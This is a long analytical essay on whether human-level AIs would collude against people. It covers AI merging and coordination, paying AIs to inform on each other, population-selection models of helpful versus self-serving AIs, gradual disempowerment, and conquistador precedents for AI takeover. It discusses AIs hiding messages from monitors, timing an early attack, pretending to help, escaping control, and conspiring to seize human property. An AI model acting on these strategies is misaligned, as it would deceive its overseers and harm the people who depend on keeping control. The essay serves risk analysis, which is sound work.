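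An AI gains little from joining other AIs to rob people if it expects them to rob it afterwards. Suppose five equally strong AIs have taken everything people own. Any three of them could then rob the other two, and two of those three could rob the third. Unless the five can make a binding agreement to stop, each has a 60 per cent chance of being robbed. If they can make one, the fear of being robbed next, which Hanson describes, no longer protects anybody.

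The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, described a way for AIs to side with each other. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which requires monitoring managers whose interests differ from the owners'. Two AIs could instead build a third AI that pursued a weighted average of their goals, then hand everything over to it. They would need to check it only once, while building it. Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton in this way.

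For example, suppose the new AI can choose among three plans. The first is worth 10 points to AI A and 2 to AI B, the second is worth 7 to each, and the third is worth 2 to A and 10 to B. With equal weights, the new AI chooses the second plan, which has the highest total. If A's goals have 80 per cent of the weight, it chooses the first. Merging would solve the problem of enforcement, but A and B would still have to agree on the weights, and each would have reason to bluff about its strength.

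In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai applied this to Hanson's argument and concluded that merged AIs would need no law to keep the peace among themselves, so trying to preserve human law for their use would probably be futile. He also noted that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that doesn't, which he saw as a competitive handicap for safe AIs. This difficulty might also be a safeguard. If each of five companies can switch off its own AI, none of those AIs can promise to stay merged with the others.

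Today's AIs cannot merge in Dai's sense, because they have no written list of goals to average. Developers can average the weights of two similar networks, but they cannot be sure what goals the result would have. Assadi argues that sharing weights would not settle every doubt, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He also thinks AIs could not fully rely on "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. One party could hide a back door that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find.

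Assadi finds simulation more useful. He told Filan that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand situations to see whether they would defraud him. An AI with a copy of another AI's weights could test the other AI in a similar way. But an AI that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

People could use many of the tools that AIs might use to check each other's honesty. They can already test open-weight models, and developers have the weights of their own models. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could tell a trustworthy design for a new AI from a fraudulent one, but they are considering AIs far more capable than people. If human-level AIs discovered a new way to check each other's honesty, skilled people could probably learn it too. The AIs would still have no such way to check people's honesty, so people would have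 to earn trust through contracts, courts and a record of keeping promises.

Copies of one model may hardly need to check on each other to cooperate. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) describes how AIs that reason in the same way might cooperate without communicating. Each would infer that if it decided to keep a bargain, the others would too. People could not reproduce this reasoning and so could not join. According to the essay, all superintelligences would think alike because there is one best way to reason. Human-level AIs would not yet reason that way, so for them the argument applies mainly to copies.

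### What AIs would have in common

*A Common-Sense Case* does not consider this unusual form of cooperation necessary. It mainly argues that strong parties can exploit a weak one even if they hate each other, as rival colonial powers have done, because they negotiate with each other more often and more easily than the weak party can with either. Each round of talks gives them another chance to improve their terms at the weak party's expense.

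Human-level AIs could have this advantage, because it depends on speed as well as intelligence. If they work at 50 times human speed, which is within the range Dario Amodei expects, they could do almost a year's worth of negotiating between weekly meetings with people. But as long as AIs run on human-owned machines, people can restrict or record what they send each other. The essay argues that AIs could still hide messages in ordinary text or computer code. Its example is messages that only a superintelligence would notice, whereas human-level AIs would have to get theirs past monitors about as capable as they are.

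People could also use AIs to negotiate for them. This would remove most of the difference in speed if those AIs were loyal, but making them loyal is again the problem of alignment.

A reader commenting on the essay argues that misaligned AIs would make poor allies for one another. Their goals would differ from one another's as well as from people's, whereas partly aligned AIs would all care about people to some extent. This shared concern would give the partly aligned AIs an obvious basis for an alliance, and the misaligned AIs might then have to form a weaker alliance against them out of necessity.

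AIs that go wrong in unrelated ways would plausibly not side with each other. But AIs that share a misaligned goal have an obvious reason to ally, and they might not even have to divide what they took.

Assadi thinks today's leading models already have values closer to his own than the average person's are, and he prefers Claude's moral reasoning to any politician's. But his evidence is what the models write, and a model could learn to write the same things without holding those values.

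### What it would cost to leave people out

Even AIs that trusted each other would have to decide whether robbing people was worth the trouble. Hanson observed that a group has to own enough to justify the effort of organising against it. The fear of being robbed next would also discourage an AI from joining in, but how much depends on what the AI stands to gain.

Suppose an AI's property is worth 100 and its share of people's property would be worth 10. The AI gains on average from robbing people as long as doing so adds less than about 9 percentage points to its own risk of losing everything. If its share would be worth 100, it gains on average even if robbing people adds 49 points. An AI's fear of being robbed next therefore protects people best when they own little. At the start, when people own nearly everything, they would have to rely more on their own strength and on the AIs' need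 for their help.

Assadi supports his view with the history of Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and banned private trade after the revolution. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent. A civil war caused some of that damage. The cases also differ because the Bolsheviks attacked almost everyone's property, while AIs that robbed only humans would keep their own property.

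Assadi also points out that Amazon does not take the goods of a man selling ice cream on the beach, though it is far better organised than he is. But a government stronger than Amazon protects them both. If AIs controlled the government, people would have no such protector.

AIs might not even need to break the law to take people's property. Hanson acknowledged that newcomers to a democracy could vote to overturn the laws that let its existing citizens prosper. If AIs had the vote and outnumbered people, they could tax savings, or farmland, which they do not need. Suppose people's property earns 3 per cent a year and a new tax takes 10 per cent of it each year. Even if people spent none of it, half would be gone in about nine years. AIs can have property rights without having votes, so this danger comes mainly from giving them political power.

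Whether AIs would side with each other also depends a lot on how clearly society separates them from people. If people are an obvious special case, an AI is less likely to fear being attacked next. Grace warns that a clear dividing line would also make an attack easier to organise, because each AI would expect the others to join in. Current law draws such a line by treating all AIs, but no humans, as property.

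Grace therefore hopes for a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures, with no separate laws for each group. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson similarly recommends that people and AIs live among each other and share institutions, so that natural alliances include both. A small number of AIs from three or four companies would be much easier to tell apart from people, and from each other, than a large and varied population.

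### Informers and early attackers

Rival AIs might also expose each other to humans or attack before an alliance could form. An AI that wants the whole world for its own goals has to defeat both humans and every other AI, so it may be under pressure to attack before too many rivals appear.

Suppose there is only one AI at first, and it has a 1 per cent chance of defeating humanity. If humanity is defeated, all the AIs that exist by then fight over the world, each with an equal chance of winning. If the first AI's chance against humanity doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half, waiting five years raises its overall chance of ending up in charge to about 4 per cent, so it should wait. If the number of AIs doubles every year while its chance against humanity grows by half, waiting five years lowers its overall chance to about 0.2 per cent. It then does best to attack at once,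 even with only a 1 per cent chance of success.

A series of failed attacks would warn people of the danger. But the argument for expecting such attacks applies only to AIs that want everything and cannot agree to share it, and it depends on the number of AIs growing quickly. A lasting cap on their number would remove much of the pressure to attack early, so there would be fewer attacks by weak AIs but also fewer warnings.

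People could also reward AIs for informing on each other. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children can pay informers from a treasure chest, but only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

The comparison suggests that rewards could work while AIs are weak. Suppose five AIs plot to seize something worth 100 and share it equally, and get nothing if they fail. If people pay 5 for information, each AI does better by informing as long as the plot has less than a 25 per cent chance of success. A few human-level AIs would probably have a much lower chance.

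Yudkowsky and Soares think rewards for informing would be least reliable when people used AIs to help build an aligned superintelligence. Once that project succeeded, misaligned AIs would never get another chance to take control, so they would weigh the reward against everything they could hope to gain in the future and search especially hard for a way to work together.

### How a small number changes the argument

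A conspiracy among a few AIs is easier to keep secret than one among many. Grace points out that three agents who are together as powerful as everyone else combined would find it easier to organise a takeover than millions would. If each member has an independent 20 per cent chance of informing, a plot among three AIs stays secret about half the time, a plot among ten 11 per cent of the time, and a plot among thirty about 0.1 per cent of the time.

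Running more copies of the same AIs may not make it more likely that one will inform on the others, because copies that all make the same choice amount to only one potential informer. Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that one to five companies might each run a million copies of one to three top AIs, and that about ten minds would then "decide almost everything".

On the other hand, fewer AIs means fewer chances for one of them to start trouble. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing some human property, and that the first seizure could set off others. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one AI does so is 2.5 per cent with five AIs and 39 per cent with a hundred. A small number is therefore safer if one AI can start a collapse alone, but more dangerous if a takeover depends on secrecy, because fewer AIs would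 have to keep the secret.

The participants in this debate cannot derive these probabilities from general principles. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* appeals to experience instead, claiming that power-seeking agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring each other. But the relationships people can observe today are mostly ones that lasted, and a fair count would have to include rivals that destroyed each other long ago, which are easy to overlook. A more direct test would be to give AIs from different companies a chance to gain by working together against people's interests, and record how often one of them reported the others.

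## Population models of humans and AIs sharing resources

AIs could displace people even if they never attacked or robbed them. The AIs that copy themselves most might be the ones that do least for people, and over time they could take up a growing share of the energy, land and money that both need. Some writers have studied this with equations from biology, and others with stories about competing companies.

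The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might treat humans kindly because they would depend on humans to exist. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, of MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering, turn this idea into a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). They find that dependence can make AIs helpful, but only if people favour the helpful ones and the AIs go on needing people.

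### Helping people as insurance

In the model, lineages of AIs compete to make copies of themselves. Each instance is a fixed amount of computing power, so population size measures hardware. Each cycle of training and deployment lasts from three months to a year. In a normal cycle, an instance can spend all its resources on making more copies, or divert some of those resources to providing a service to people, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call such help "aligned" behaviour, regardless of the AI's goals.

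Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable them all at once. Humans then try to restore the instances that helped. Helping slows a lineage's growth a little in normal cycles, but it saves many of its instances after a failure. Lineages that happen to have the best mixture of helpful and self-serving instances grow fastest in the long run and eventually outnumber the others, even if the AIs don't understand why.

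The formula for the best mixture uses these symbols:

- f is the share of a lineage's instances that help people.
- p is the chance of a shared failure in any one cycle.
- c is the cost of helping, as a fraction of an instance's resources in a normal cycle.
- s is humans' accuracy. They restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-serving one with probability 1 − s.
- r is 2s − 1, the difference between those two probabilities.
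- h_H is humans' repair capacity, meaning how many instances reach the next cycle for each one that humans restore.
- h_A is the AIs' own repair capacity, meaning how many instances reach the next cycle for each disabled one without human help.

If humans offer restoration but no other reward, selection favours this share of helpful instances:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which is higher when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The formula subtracts the next term because humans restore some self-serving instances by mistake, and the last term because AIs that can repair themselves need less human help.

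Suppose the chance of failure is 0.02 per cycle, helping costs 0.04 of an instance's resources, and humans judge correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the AIs cannot repair themselves, the favoured share is 0.5 − 0.1225 = 0.3775, or about 38 per cent.

Over 50 cycles with one failure, and with h_H equal to 1, a lineage with a mixture of helpful and unhelpful instances grows larger than one in which all or none help. A lineage that never helps keeps 10 per cent of its instances after the failure. A lineage with 38 per cent helpful instances keeps about 40 per cent and loses 1.5 per cent of its growth in each normal cycle, so it ends up about 1.9 times as large as the lineage that never helps. If all its instances helped, it would keep 90 per cent after the failure but lose 4 per cent in every normal cycle, and it would end up about 1.2 times as large as the lineage that never helps.

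The table shows how the favoured share changes with humans' accuracy and the AIs' ability to repair themselves.

| Humans' accuracy | AIs cannot repair themselves | AIs' repair capacity is 10% of humans' | 20% of humans' | 30% of humans' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| 90% | 38% | 26% | 13% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

If people judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, selection favours no help once the AIs' repair capacity reaches about 31 per cent of humans'. If people judge correctly less than about 75 per cent of the time, selection favours no help even from AIs that cannot repair themselves. Butler's suggestion therefore leaves out an important condition, which is that helping gives a lineage an advantage only if people can tell that it helped. When helpful AIs make humanity richer and better at repairing machines, every lineage benefits, including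 those that contributed nothing.

People do much better if they also reward helpful AIs in normal cycles, for instance with money or hardware. Selection favours a fully helpful lineage once r times the reward is at least as large as what an instance gives up by helping. In the worked case, a reward worth 5 per cent of an instance's normal resources is enough. Customers already pay for AIs they find useful, so this case may be closer to the present than one in which people only make repairs. But customers may pay for things that are bad for people in general, and the reward then favours harmful behaviour.

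### How the incentive to help can disappear

The AI population can grow too large for people to look after. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which all AI instances share a fixed amount of human repair capacity. In their worked case, if the AIs' own capacity starts at 10 per cent of humans', the favoured share is 26 per cent. If the AI population doubles, each instance can expect half as much human help, and the favoured share falls to 13 per cent. The share reaches zero when the population is a little more than three times its original size, even though the AIs are unchanged and people judge them just as carefully.

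This loss of helpful behaviour is permanent if the AIs can keep growing in number without human help. If they cannot, failures keep reducing their numbers, and helpful behaviour may return. A lasting limit on the number of AIs would therefore protect their incentive to help, as well as making them easier to defeat. The argument does not apply to repairs such as software patches, because a single patch can fix any number of copies.

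AIs might also invest in their own repair systems. In the worked case, each unit of resources that a lineage spends on helping people brings it 20 units of extra restoration. If better technology made self-repair more productive than that, selection would favour lineages that put their spare resources into self-repair and did nothing for people. The change would be abrupt, because whichever kind of insurance yields more restoration per unit of resources replaces the other completely.

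People may also stop judging AIs carefully, because checking what an AI has done takes effort and people who do no checking still share the benefits of helpful AIs. In one worked case, AIs cannot repair themselves, careful judges are right 90 per cent of the time, and everyone else restores AIs at random. Selection then favours any help only if more than about 62 per cent of people judge carefully. If fewer do, the careful judges get little in return for their effort.

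Lo and Zhao treat careful judging as an inherited trait that slows the growth of the human families that have it. In their model, careful judges die out when everyone shares the benefits equally. Human evolution is far too slow for this to matter in the coming decades, but people can neglect a shared task without evolving to do so. A government could solve much of the problem by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors, as governments do for food safety.

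As long as humans decide which AIs may run, they can punish self-serving ones by allowing them fewer copies. In one example, helping genuinely reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Humans misjudge 10 per cent of the AIs that don't pretend or escape. Genuinely helpful AIs do best only if the penalty cuts an AI's copies by between about 12 and 56 per cent. Openly self-serving AIs do best below that range and pretenders do best above it, because humans punish some genuinely helpful AIs by mistake but never catch successful pretenders.

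### When some help is too little

AIs could go on helping people and still not help enough. To study this, Lo and Zhao add an equation for the growth of the human population:

human growth = γ + Λ × (f × β₊ − (1 − f) × β₋)

γ is humanity's growth rate without AIs, β₊ is the benefit of helpful activity, and β₋ is the harm from self-serving activity. Λ measures how strongly AIs affect people, and it rises with the ratio of AIs to humans. If Λ can rise without limit, people survive in the long run only if the helpful share of AI activity is above β₋/(β₊ + β₋). If Λ has a limit, the required share is lower, because humanity's growth can offset some of the harm.

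If Λ has no limit and helpful activity does twice as much good as self-serving activity does harm, people need a helpful share above one third. The 38 per cent in the worked case is just enough. When AIs have a fifth of humans' repair capacity, the share falls to 13 per cent, which is too low. The human population then eventually shrinks towards zero, provided the AIs can outgrow people without human help.

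The conditions for people to get enough help are much stricter than those for them to get any. If people judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, selection favours some help until the AIs' repair capacity reaches 31 per cent of humans', but people get enough help only while it is below about 4 per cent. If the AIs' repair capacity is negligible, people need to judge correctly about 87 per cent of the time to get enough help, compared with 75 per cent to get any.

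In the model, AIs that depend completely on human repairs cannot drive humanity to extinction, even if they help too little. As the human population shrinks, people can make fewer repairs, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. With fewer AIs doing harm, people can recover. In one simulation, the human population declined, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and then the AI population began to grow again. The protection is only partial, because many people could be worse off or die during such a cycle.

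If AIs can repair themselves, a growing human population encourages them to help more and a shrinking one encourages them to help less. The outcome can then depend on chance. In two simulations with the same starting point, the human population grew without limit after five shared failures in the first human generation, but headed towards zero after only one. The extra failures held back the AIs while people built up their repair capacity. From that starting point, 52 per cent of 1,000 simulated histories reached a sufficient helpful share within ten human generations.

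### How much depends on the model's assumptions

Lo and Zhao chose their equation for human population growth because it was simple, not because they derived it from how economies work, and all their results about human survival depend on it. In reality, AIs might affect people's incomes or freedom without affecting how many children people have, or the harm might appear suddenly at a certain level of AI activity. Their protection result also assumes that AIs' influence has an upper limit and that people's repair capacity falls to zero as the human population does.

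The formula for the favoured share does not use the growth equation, but it assumes that every cycle is either normal or a complete shared failure, and that instances of a lineage choose independently whether to help. Copies of one human-level AI might well act together instead. A lineage could then no longer insure itself by mixing helpful and self-serving copies, so selection would favour either complete helpfulness or none. In the worked case, it favours none once the AIs' repair capacity exceeds about 2.5 per cent of humans', compared with 31 per cent when instances choose independently.

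Selection is slow. In three simulated cases where human controls had ended, the typical mixture of lineages took 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to the mixture that selection favours. Even at four cycles a year, that is 150 to 550 years. Most of the coexistence results assume that the AIs have already reached the favoured mixture. If AIs stay near human level for only a year or two, such selection will hardly have begun. Developers can change an AI's behaviour much faster, for better or worse.

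Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the model, so Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, with AIs that could not repair themselves. The favoured share was enough for people in 2.4 per cent of the combinations, and in 36 per cent when humans also gave AIs a reward worth 20 per cent of their normal resources. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that these percentages depend on the ranges they chose and are not probabilities of survival. The increase is still informative because it comes from changing what people offer the AIs.

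### A model of mutual benefit

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, starts from the ecology of mutualism, in which two species benefit each other. People need AIs for tasks such as prediction and planning, while AIs need people for energy, maintenance and legal permission. The model gives every person and AI a score for physical security, trust and social legitimacy, and each AI a further score for its development. It combines them in one measure of how well coexistence is going:

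J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

S stands for safety, U for mutual benefit, R for how easily people can reverse changes, D for AIs' freedom to develop, and C for conflict. The Greek letters are weights. Chakraborty assumes that society always moves in the direction that raises J fastest. He proves that it will settle into a single stable state if the forces that limit growth, including governance, are stronger than the forces by which people and AIs boost each other.

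A simplified simulation tracks human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AIs, and 7 per cent to a lasting state in which both sides gained little. Coexistence was most common when AIs started at a low or moderate level of development. The standard case scored 0.99 on a coexistence index, and removing governance reduced the score to 0.32. Excessive governance prevented domination but also kept AIs from becoming useful, which reduced the score to 0.35.

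The percentages describe an evenly spaced grid of starting points and don't measure how likely each is in reality. Governance helps in the proof because Chakraborty's equations assume that it reduces instability. His assumption about J is harder to accept, since it means that the quality of coexistence can never decline. The main model therefore cannot represent an arms race or any other prisoner's dilemma. The proof of a single stable state also cannot apply to the simulated society, which ended up in three different states.

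Lo and Zhao ask whether an AI that took people's help and gave nothing back would spread faster than its rivals, a question Chakraborty leaves out. If it would, an arrangement that benefits both sides can still fail. In both models, control can be too strict as well as too weak. Harsh penalties favour pretence in one, and heavy regulation prevents useful development in the other.

### Selection by competing companies

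Selection could also favour uncooperative AIs through ordinary business competition. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes this case without equations. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, for the following reasons:

1. Companies and governments will adapt AIs in different ways, so the AIs will vary.
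2. Users will copy the variants that are most useful in competition and abandon the others.
3. AIs with fewer moral restrictions will have more options and will tend to win.
4. AIs that gain influence will be able to shape later AIs, which will leave people with less control over what they are like.

For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can sometimes profit by breaking the law. New generations of AIs could also follow each other far more quickly than human ones, which would give selection many chances to act.

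*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at people's expense. This definition doesn't depend on motive, so an AI behaves selfishly if it helps engineers build a more capable AI that happens to be harder for people to understand.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that some kinds of evolution are much less Darwinian than others. Foresight Institute's summary of a talk by Boudry, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, compares AI development to the domestication of dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. On this view, AIs are unlikely to become selfish or power-hungry even in a highly competitive race. But in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and accepts that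 it works in software too.

Breeding describes current AI development better than natural selection does, because companies deliberately train their models and decide which ones to run. But breeders produce what buyers want, and some buyers may want an AI that breaks rules discreetly. The comparison to breeding also weakens once AIs design their successors or spread without permission. Having only a few lineages would leave selection less variety to act on, though users can still create variety by giving copies of one model different instructions.

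Competition could cause harm even if no particular AI was to blame. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a hypothetical "production web". Software that can do managers' jobs spreads through most industries, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until they can operate without outside business. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can show in court that they do harm. By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

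Critch tells the story in three versions. In one, managers lose their jobs first; in another, engineers do; and in the third, banks automate instead of being bypassed. All three end the same way because companies face the same pressure to produce. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, whoever is in front. Similarly, correcting or shutting down one company's AI might change little, because another would take its place. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as aligning individual AIs.

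One objection is that these companies' AIs must be misaligned, because aligned AIs would warn their owners and ask what to do. But the owners might have told them to stop asking because waiting for answers slowed the company down. Each owner could regret this and still be unwilling to be the only one to change.

The more care slows a company's growth, the faster it would fall behind careless competitors. Suppose two companies start at the same size. If the careless one grows by 10 per cent a year and the careful one by 9 per cent, the careless one will be about 1.6 times as large after 50 years. If the careful one grows by only 5 per cent, the careless one will be about ten times as large. When care slows growth only slightly, governments have decades to respond, and customers may be willing to pay for care. Critch's story is most convincing for activities in which consulting people slows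 the work a great deal.

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, whose main author is Katja Grace, raises two further objections. The first is that no known competition of this kind has had an outcome as bad as human extinction. The second is that AI might make competition less destructive. For example, rivals in an arms race may stop racing if they have better information about who is ahead, because racing seems worthwhile only if each is somewhat unsure who will win.

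### Losing influence while remaining numerous

People could also become richer and more numerous while losing control of their future, which would look like a success in a model that only counts people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this loss of control could happen without any AI seeking power. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs replace people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

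A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less need to please its citizens than one that taxes their wages. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in others. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its developer's intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

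Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people start with nearly all income, total income grows by 20 per cent a year, and people's income grows by 5 per cent. After 20 years, people are about 2.7 times as rich, but their share has fallen to about 7 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, perhaps because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment if the prices of necessities rise faster than people's incomes.

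In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies and machines, and AIs could invest on their behalf. If AIs earned wages too, governments could tax them. For example, if AIs earned 80 per cent of all income, taxing their income at 60 per cent and paying the revenue to people would raise people's share from 20 to 68 per cent.

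Davidson also doubts that the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control if they had truthful AIs to warn them. He thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AIs or end with a small group of humans in power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AIs is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

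This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it should not reassure most people. Those who own no shares would live on whatever the government gave them. If it stopped, they would have no wages to live on and could not put pressure on it by striking. Even leaders might keep only their titles, if AIs made so many decisions that nobody could tell which ones to overrule.

With only a few human-level AIs, the process would probably be slower and less complete. A hundred thousand instances could not replace most of the world's workers, and without bodies they could not do most physical jobs. They could still take over much of the work of running governments and large companies, since relatively few people do it. People's influence may also weaken before AIs replace them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants.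 If these teams win because they are more efficient, but the AIs shape the teams' judgements, important work may reflect human values less and less even while humans officially do it.

Davidson argues that a gradual loss would leave time to understand the problem and respond, with AIs' help. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. Formal authority might not be enough to regain it. For example, a parliament may have the legal power to dismiss the AIs running its tax system, courts and power grid, but have nobody left who knows how to run those systems.

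## Historical and biological comparisons

Societies have lost control of their own affairs many times, sometimes to newcomers they vastly outnumbered. Those newcomers were human, so each case is useful only to the extent that it resembles a few AIs living among people.

### Conquest by a few hundred men

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three cases from the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire, which had several million people, in a little over two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men and took the emperor, Atahualpa, hostage at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers,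 seized ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the trade there.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with a tiny share of global resources and only a modest lead in technology and cunning, even if it knows little about the place and its members fight each other. If that is right, human-level AIs might be able to take over without the huge numbers that Karnofsky imagined. But the conquerors also had other advantages. The table gives rough figures, using the capture of Malacca in 1511 for Afonso.

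| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso at Malacca |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | 500 at first, 1,000 at the final siege | 168 | 1,500 |
| Local or hired allies | 80,000 to 200,000 at the final siege | Few at first, many later | 800 |
| Opponents | 80,000 to 300,000 at the final siege | Several thousand lightly armed men at the first meeting | 20,000 |
| Epidemic | During the war | Before the Spaniards arrived | None |
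| Opponents' guns | None | None | Many |

Cortés would almost certainly have lost without his allies. Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army that took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. When the Spaniards tried to slip out of the city a year earlier, Aztec warriors killed half of them and thousands of their allies in one night. According to Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. Many of them resented Aztec rule and welcomed help against it. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

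Disease also helped the Spanish. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle et al., 2002) estimates that the smallpox epidemic of 1519 to 1520 killed 5 to 8 million people. The new Aztec emperor died of it during the war. In Peru, smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war over the throne. Kokotajlo at first responded to critics by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew that limit after reading three history books.

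Even an epidemic that killed nine-tenths of an army of 300,000 would leave it outnumbering 500 invaders by 60 to one, though this ratio doesn't account for the effect on the chain of command when most officers die. The University of Warwick lecture notes *The Conquest of the Mainland* point out that smallpox must also have struck Cortés's native allies, and that the Aztecs held out for about a year despite it.

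Historians disagree most about weapons. Cortés had 13 muskets and 14 cannon, his powder got wet in river crossings, and many of his men swapped their steel armour for cotton because of the heat. But on open ground, steel swords were far better than weapons of wood and stone. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), a review in Times Higher Education, objects that Restall underrates the Spaniards' mounted lancers. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, argues that technology belongs at the centre of the story if it includes ships, navigation and printing as well as weapons. Ships let the Spaniards bring more men and horses to Mexico, while the Aztecs had no way to threaten Spain.

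In Asia, Europeans faced opponents who also had guns and steel. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, write that 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed India's Mughal empire as Pizarro destroyed the Inca empire. The Portuguese took ports and held them with artillery forts. They never completed this plan, because Afonso de Albuquerque failed to capture Aden in 1513 and the Red Sea route stayed open to their rivals. Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, considers military innovation insignificant in Europe's expansion before the Industrial Revolution, and instead credits local allies and, above all, Europeans' deference to powerful states elsewhere.

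The cases show that a small force could win a foothold without an epidemic or much advantage in weapons, but not that it could win an empire. They still illustrate a method, which Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. He thinks the conquistadors were good at this because they had practice. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for generations, while the Aztecs and Incas had never met such people.

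Some expeditions failed even in the Americas. Kokotajlo guesses that, besides those of Cortés and Pizarro, between six and twelve parties wandered about, found little and starved. If those two were the only successes, between one in four and one in seven expeditions succeeded. However, most of the others never found an empire to attack, so this rate is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work.

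The conquistadors also conquered more easily where power was centralised. According to the University of Warwick lecture, the Aztec and Inca empires fell faster than many smaller, less organised peoples because whoever held the ruler and the capital could use the existing system of tribute. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to capture, kept their independence until the 1880s. A country that ran its taxes, courts and power grid through one computer system would be easier to capture for the same reason.

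The comparison is weakest on supplies. Cortés could destroy his own ships because his men could live on Mexican food and water. Human-level AIs without bodies would depend on the people they were fighting for electricity and repairs. Those people could cut the power to a data centre much more easily than the Aztecs could starve the Spaniards, so the AIs would need human allies from the start. Kokotajlo imagines a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge, which would be fairly close to what happened in Mexico.

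The comparison also depends on other assumptions that may not hold. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* acknowledges assuming that the AIs are misaligned, that their interests differ, and that some of them can foresee falling behind the others. It also assumes that no AI quickly gains an overwhelming lead.

### A company that became a government

The East India Company, a private business, got further than Afonso. It received its royal charter in 1600 and spent more than a century mainly as a trader. Kinkel (2019) notes in *Empires of the Weak*, a review of a book by Sharman, that many colonies began as private ventures and that their right to trade depended on the goodwill of local powers.

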